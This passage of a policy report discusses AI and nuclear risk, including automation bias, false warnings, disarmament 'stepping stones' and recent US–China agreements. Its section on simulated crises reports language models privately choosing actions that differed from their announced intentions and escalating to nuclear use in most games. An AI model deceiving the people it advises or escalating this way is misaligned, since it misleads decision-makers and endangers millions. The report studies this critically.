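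People also tend to trust computers too much, a habit known as automation bias. Lin imagines an automated system that collects data from satellites and radars, interprets it and recommends a response to a national leader. The leader would still make the decision, but would have no other information. This arrangement would still satisfy a promise to keep a human "in the loop", so Lin prefers terms such as "meaningful human control", which at least prompt people to ask what the human is supposed to do.

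In November 1979, a training tape loaded by mistake into an American warning computer caused a false warning of an attack. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real, because the tape reproduced what the sensors would show in a real attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to discover the mistake. An AI might have done better with other information, such as training records, but only if its designers had thought to provide it.

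Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a similar case. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because a real attack would probably have been larger and he knew the system was new. The article also gives the case for AI, which could recognise patterns faster than people and so give leaders more time to decide.

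The danger of a false warning depends on a country's forces. Lin notes that a country with missiles in fixed silos may feel pressure to launch them before an incoming attack destroys them. Britain's submarine on patrol can normally wait. For Britain, a false report that an enemy had located the submarine would be more dangerous than a false report of missiles heading for London.

AI could raise nuclear risks without being part of nuclear command. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, treats AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a separate source of risk. Lin gives the example of an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also supported nuclear forces, their owner might think a nuclear attack was coming.

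Lin is open to some nuclear uses of AI, such as predicting which parts will fail, helping plan missile routes and controlling access to weapons. He considers a use less risky if mistakes would do little harm, people have time to check the output and operators can isolate the system when it fails. When AI advises a leader during a crisis, mistakes could do great harm and there is little time to check the output. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information and reinforce their blind spots.

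### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

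In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited or battlefield attacks. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model made a concession, although eight of the options allowed it. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a stated deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it always reached tactical nuclear use and won six of eight. Its opponents sometimes predicted from its earlier restraint that it would not strike. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenario, because they came with different stories.

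The games also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and the opponent saw only the result. Abaimov and Ingram describe a similar problem, in which one side knows something about a malfunction that the other does not. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions that accidents escalated to that level.

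*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only make a conflict worse. According to the post, 46 accidents occurred across the 21 games. If each nuclear-level action carries a 10% risk of an accident, ten such actions would produce at least one accident about 65% of the time. Payne includes the two accidental wars in GPT-5.2's results, so accidents may have raised some of his other figures too. The scoring also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game.

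In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games teach us about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalated, because models learn from writing on nuclear strategy that is full of threats and resolve. This includes public statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that adversaries will believe their threats. Models see much less of officials' private doubts.

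Payne agrees that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. His 95% figure is a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. His finding that advice can change sharply with the situation is more useful and has some support from another study. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland and found that presenting it in terms of coercion raised their escalation rate from 10.7% to 28.6%. A leader who saw only the final recommendation might not know how much the wording of the question had affected it.

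### Faster missiles

Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound, covering 1,000 km in about ten minutes, while an ordinary cruise missile takes over an hour. Long-range ballistic missiles already fly faster than this. The main difference is that hypersonic missiles can fly lower and manoeuvre, so ground radar may detect them later and the defender may not know where they are going.

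Wilkening (2020) identifies two further sources of confusion. A defender may not know whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, especially if the attacker uses the same type of missile for both. If the defender keeps nuclear and conventional forces at the same site, it may also not know which the attacker is targeting. In either case, a leader could mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. Wilkening suggests keeping nuclear and conventional forces apart, and keeping hypersonic weapons far enough away to give the other side more warning.

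Others think the danger is smaller. In the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, Paul Bernstein and Harrison Menke judged that Russia's hypersonic weapons were unlikely to change strategic stability fundamentally in the near term, according to a summary in *Strategic Insights*, published by INSS, an American military research institute. For Britain, faster missiles mainly threaten London, the naval headquarters at Northwood and the submarines in port. They do not help an enemy find the submarine at sea, and its captain can still retaliate after the other targets have been destroyed.

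## Ingram's proposals for dialogue, risk reduction and arms control

Britain can act alone to protect its computers and choose its submarines, but most of Ingram's other proposals need rivals to cooperate. The Stepping Stones approach, his plan for achieving that cooperation, builds on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

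NPT members agreed on 13 disarmament steps in 2000 and a 64-point plan in 2010, but then made little progress. Ingram and Downman (2019), in *Stepping Stones to Disarmament*, explain that nuclear-weapon states think each of these steps would reduce their security too much. These states also fear that merely opening negotiations could create pressure they cannot control. Ingram proposes dividing the large steps into smaller ones.

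### What counts as a stepping stone

Ingram and Downman say a stepping stone must contribute to disarmament, for example by building trust or reducing the risk of nuclear war. It must not significantly weaken a country against its rivals or require their relations to improve first. A government can take such a step alone or with others, with or without a formal agreement.

Their main example is promises not to attack or threaten countries that have no nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear states have asked for decades for a legally binding promise without exceptions. Most nuclear-weapon states exclude any country they judge to be violating the NPT. Ingram and Downman suggest narrowing this exception to countries with a secret nuclear arsenal.

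They value such steps as much for showing that a government intends to go further as for directly reducing nuclear risks or tensions. But a step that demands almost nothing of a government is weak evidence of its intentions. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is sincere about disarmament. If 90% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would take a step, seeing the government take it raises the observer's estimate only to 53%. If just 20% of insincere governments would take it, the estimate rises to 82%. Ingram expects that lasting progress will need a series of steps. Ten undemanding steps like the first would raise the estimate to 76% if each were independent evidence, but a government that takes one step for show will probably take the next for show too.

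Ingram expects the most from the nuclear-weapon states, because only they can give up their weapons. He wants them to explain when they might use nuclear weapons and to bring defence officials into meetings with disarmament diplomats. He asks non-nuclear states to point out the most dangerous practices, propose steps, invite the nuclear-weapon states to revise those proposals, and take those states' security concerns seriously. He thinks pressure and shaming mostly make nuclear-weapon states defensive.

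Sweden presented the approach at an NPT meeting in spring 2019, and ministers from 16 countries adopted it in Stockholm that June. Their group, the Stockholm Initiative, included American allies such as Germany and Japan as well as supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Stockholm Initiative's *Stepping Stones for Advancing Nuclear Disarmament* sets out 22 steps that its ministers agreed on in Berlin in February 2020, 13 for states with nuclear weapons and nine for all states. By May 2024 the group had 14 members, according to its *Stepping up efforts* (2024), which does not list Indonesia or New Zealand.

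This is the clearest case of governments taking up Ingram's ideas. The evidence for his role comes mainly from him and BASIC, but Sweden funded BASIC's work on the project, and the Swedish and BASIC papers of April 2019 sort the steps into the same four categories.

### Steps on new technology

In their report, Ingram and Downman address cyber attacks by asking nuclear-weapon states to include cyber weaknesses in their assessments of nuclear risk and to discuss them with other countries. The eventual goal might be a code of conduct limiting the development of cyber weapons for use against nuclear command and control.

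Sweden's *Unlocking disarmament diplomacy through a “stepping stone” approach* (2019) also proposes agreements to avoid undermining command and control. It names AI, autonomous vehicles and hypersonic weapons as possible dangers but makes no separate proposals for them. The Berlin list covers cyber threats and "disruptive technologies" in a single step, a dialogue among nuclear-armed states about reducing nuclear risks.

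In 2021 Ingram proposed a permanent forum in Geneva where diplomats and defence officials could discuss cyber weapons, AI, autonomous vehicles and sensors. He also suggested that countries agree not to target each other's nuclear command and control facilities, and avoid developing systems that reduce confidence in the strategic balance. Avoiding such systems would be especially hard, because a drone built to hunt ordinary submarines might also find missile submarines. Ingram acknowledged that these proposals were challenging and did not work them out in detail. AI appears only in his lists of relevant technologies and as a possible tool for detecting illicit weapons transfers.

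The nuclear-weapon states have not adopted the cyber code, the Geneva forum or the ban on targeting command and control, but they have taken some steps that do not involve new technology. In February 2021 the United States and Russia took one of the 22 steps by extending New START, the treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. That June, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and all five nuclear-weapon states repeated this in January 2022. Many others had called for both measures, and there is no evidence that Ingram or the Stockholm Initiative brought them about. Russia invaded Ukraine the month after the joint declaration, and Putin soon made nuclear threats.

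### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

Ingram also wants governments to plan for what they would do just after the first use of nuclear weapons. In his 2023 poll, he asked participants how governments should respond to a fictional Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Half of them saw graphics about nuclear winter before reading about the attack.

| Support for a nuclear strike on Russia | UK | US |
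|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the graphics | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 158 of 750 (21.1%) |
| Had seen the graphics | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Fall in percentage points | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Relative fall reported by Ingram | 13% | 16% |

The falls of 13% and 16% that Ingram reports are therefore relative, and the counts give slightly larger falls of 14% and 17%. If the graphics had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time in the UK and 8% of the time in the US. Neither result meets the usual 5% standard, although the report calls its findings statistically significant. With the two countries combined, the chance is about 2%, so the graphics probably did have a small effect.

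In the United States, the fall in support for a strike came entirely from Democrats. Without the graphics, 96 Democrats supported a strike, compared with 66 with them. Among all other Americans, 62 supported a strike without the graphics and 65 with them. If this pattern is real, information about nuclear winter may persuade only some voters. But researchers who compare many subgroups will sometimes find large differences by chance.

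The poll also does not show why the graphics changed people's answers. Participants may have learned that a nuclear war could cause a famine, been briefly frightened, or guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The other half saw no graphics, so the poll cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of alarming pictures. Participants rated how much several concerns had influenced them, including famine and escalation to all-out war, but the report does not give the results. The poll also did not measure whether the effect lasted.

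The graphics drew on a 2022 study's estimate that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. Scientists disagree about the size of the effect, and participants in the poll were told this. A 2018 study from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that a limited war between India and Pakistan would probably not cause a global nuclear winter.

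Ingram expects that greater awareness among politicians and the public would reduce support for using nuclear weapons, and he calls for public education in every nuclear-armed state. As a precedent, he cites strong evidence that the idea of nuclear winter influenced Reagan and Gorbachev in the 1980s. But that would show that leaders responded to what they had learned themselves, not that public opinion restrained them.

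Even among participants who had not seen the graphics, about four-fifths did not support a nuclear strike. Across both groups, 84% of British and 78% of American participants supported attempting strict global sanctions, either instead of a strike or alongside one. A leader who ordered a nuclear strike would therefore lack majority support, whether or not voters knew about nuclear winter.

### Objections to small steps and dialogue

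Some campaigners for abolishing nuclear weapons think small steps let nuclear-weapon states appear cooperative while keeping their arsenals. Ingram concedes there are good reasons to suspect these states of bad faith, since they never seriously considered giving up deterrence even after the Cold War. But he thinks the main failure has been in carrying out agreements that were already ambitious. His own long-term goals are also ambitious. When there were about 13,000 nuclear weapons worldwide, he suggested a target of 2,000 by 2035. He adds that countries can support both his approach and the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

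This answers the charge that Ingram lacks ambition, but it does not show that small steps lead to large ones. Ingram and Downman's best precedent is from 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev first declared that a nuclear war could not be won. Two years later, they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The declaration may have helped, but Gorbachev's wish for better relations could explain both events.

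Agreements about software are much harder to check than agreements about missiles. Under New START, inspectors could visit bases and count warheads. A government can copy a cyber weapon in seconds and hide it on an ordinary computer. If it showed the weapon to an inspector, the other side could fix the flaw the weapon exploits. Ingram and Downman acknowledge that a cyber code would be very hard to verify, which is partly why they begin with discussion. A promise not to interfere with nuclear command could still be useful without inspections, because a government that broke it would risk a serious crisis if the victim found out. But the victim might not find out, or might blame the wrong country.

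Rivals may refuse to talk. Ingram says fear of exposing weaknesses in command and control has held back discussion of launch-on-warning plans, under which a country would fire before incoming missiles arrived. But he says governments can take some steps without an agreement. For example, the United States or Russia could reduce the number of missiles it keeps ready to launch on warning. Other steps, such as setting up a hotline, need a willing partner.

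Supporters of deterrence may prefer to respond to new technology with stronger forces. If sensors made submarines easier to find, Britain could build more submarines and keep two at sea, or invest more in defences against drones. Some also fear that reducing the role of nuclear weapons would look weak and encourage aggression, so they want relations to improve first. Ingram sees some strength in this view but objects that, applied consistently, it would rule out any move away from nuclear threats.

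Ingram partly agrees with those who argue for stronger forces, since he advises the United States and Russia to favour weapons that are harder to destroy in a first strike. But the large NATO drone fleet that BASIC warned about would give Russia more reason to fire early. The case for stronger forces is therefore most convincing when the new forces help a country's weapons survive without threatening the other side's.

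### What governments have agreed since

In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement has the main features of a stepping stone, since neither country had to give up any military advantage and it did not depend on better relations. It also required little of either government, because neither was known to want a computer to make the decision. It does not limit the use of AI to detect an attack or advise a leader, which specialists such as Herbert Lin consider more dangerous.

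The United States and China went further on communication when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Ingram, like many others, has long recommended hotlines and contact between armed forces. An incident channel could help if, for example, an AI system broke into one country's military network and that country mistook this for the start of an attack. However, China's published list does not mention nuclear command or define an AI incident.

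Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It relies on Bessent's spoken account and cites no written agreement. The understanding he described is much broader than the 2024 statement, but also much vaguer. Bessent said AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which leaves open whether a drone could decide by itself to follow a missile submarine. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

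Limits on the weapons themselves have weakened. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. In 2019 Sweden urged them to extend the treaty for five years and use the time to negotiate a successor. They extended it, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The extension kept the limits in force for longer but did not lead to the next step that Ingram's approach aims for, in large part because Russia invaded Ukraine.

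The NPT's review conference in New York also failed, on 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a disagreement over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

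This was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. Sweden had designed its 2019 proposals to help the next conference succeed, but in 2022 Russia blocked agreement there over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Ingram's approach partly avoids such disputes, because governments can take many of the steps he proposes without every NPT member agreeing.

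Supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had more success in December 2026, when its first review conference ended with a joint declaration. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so its members could agree on the declaration without the governments that would have to disarm.
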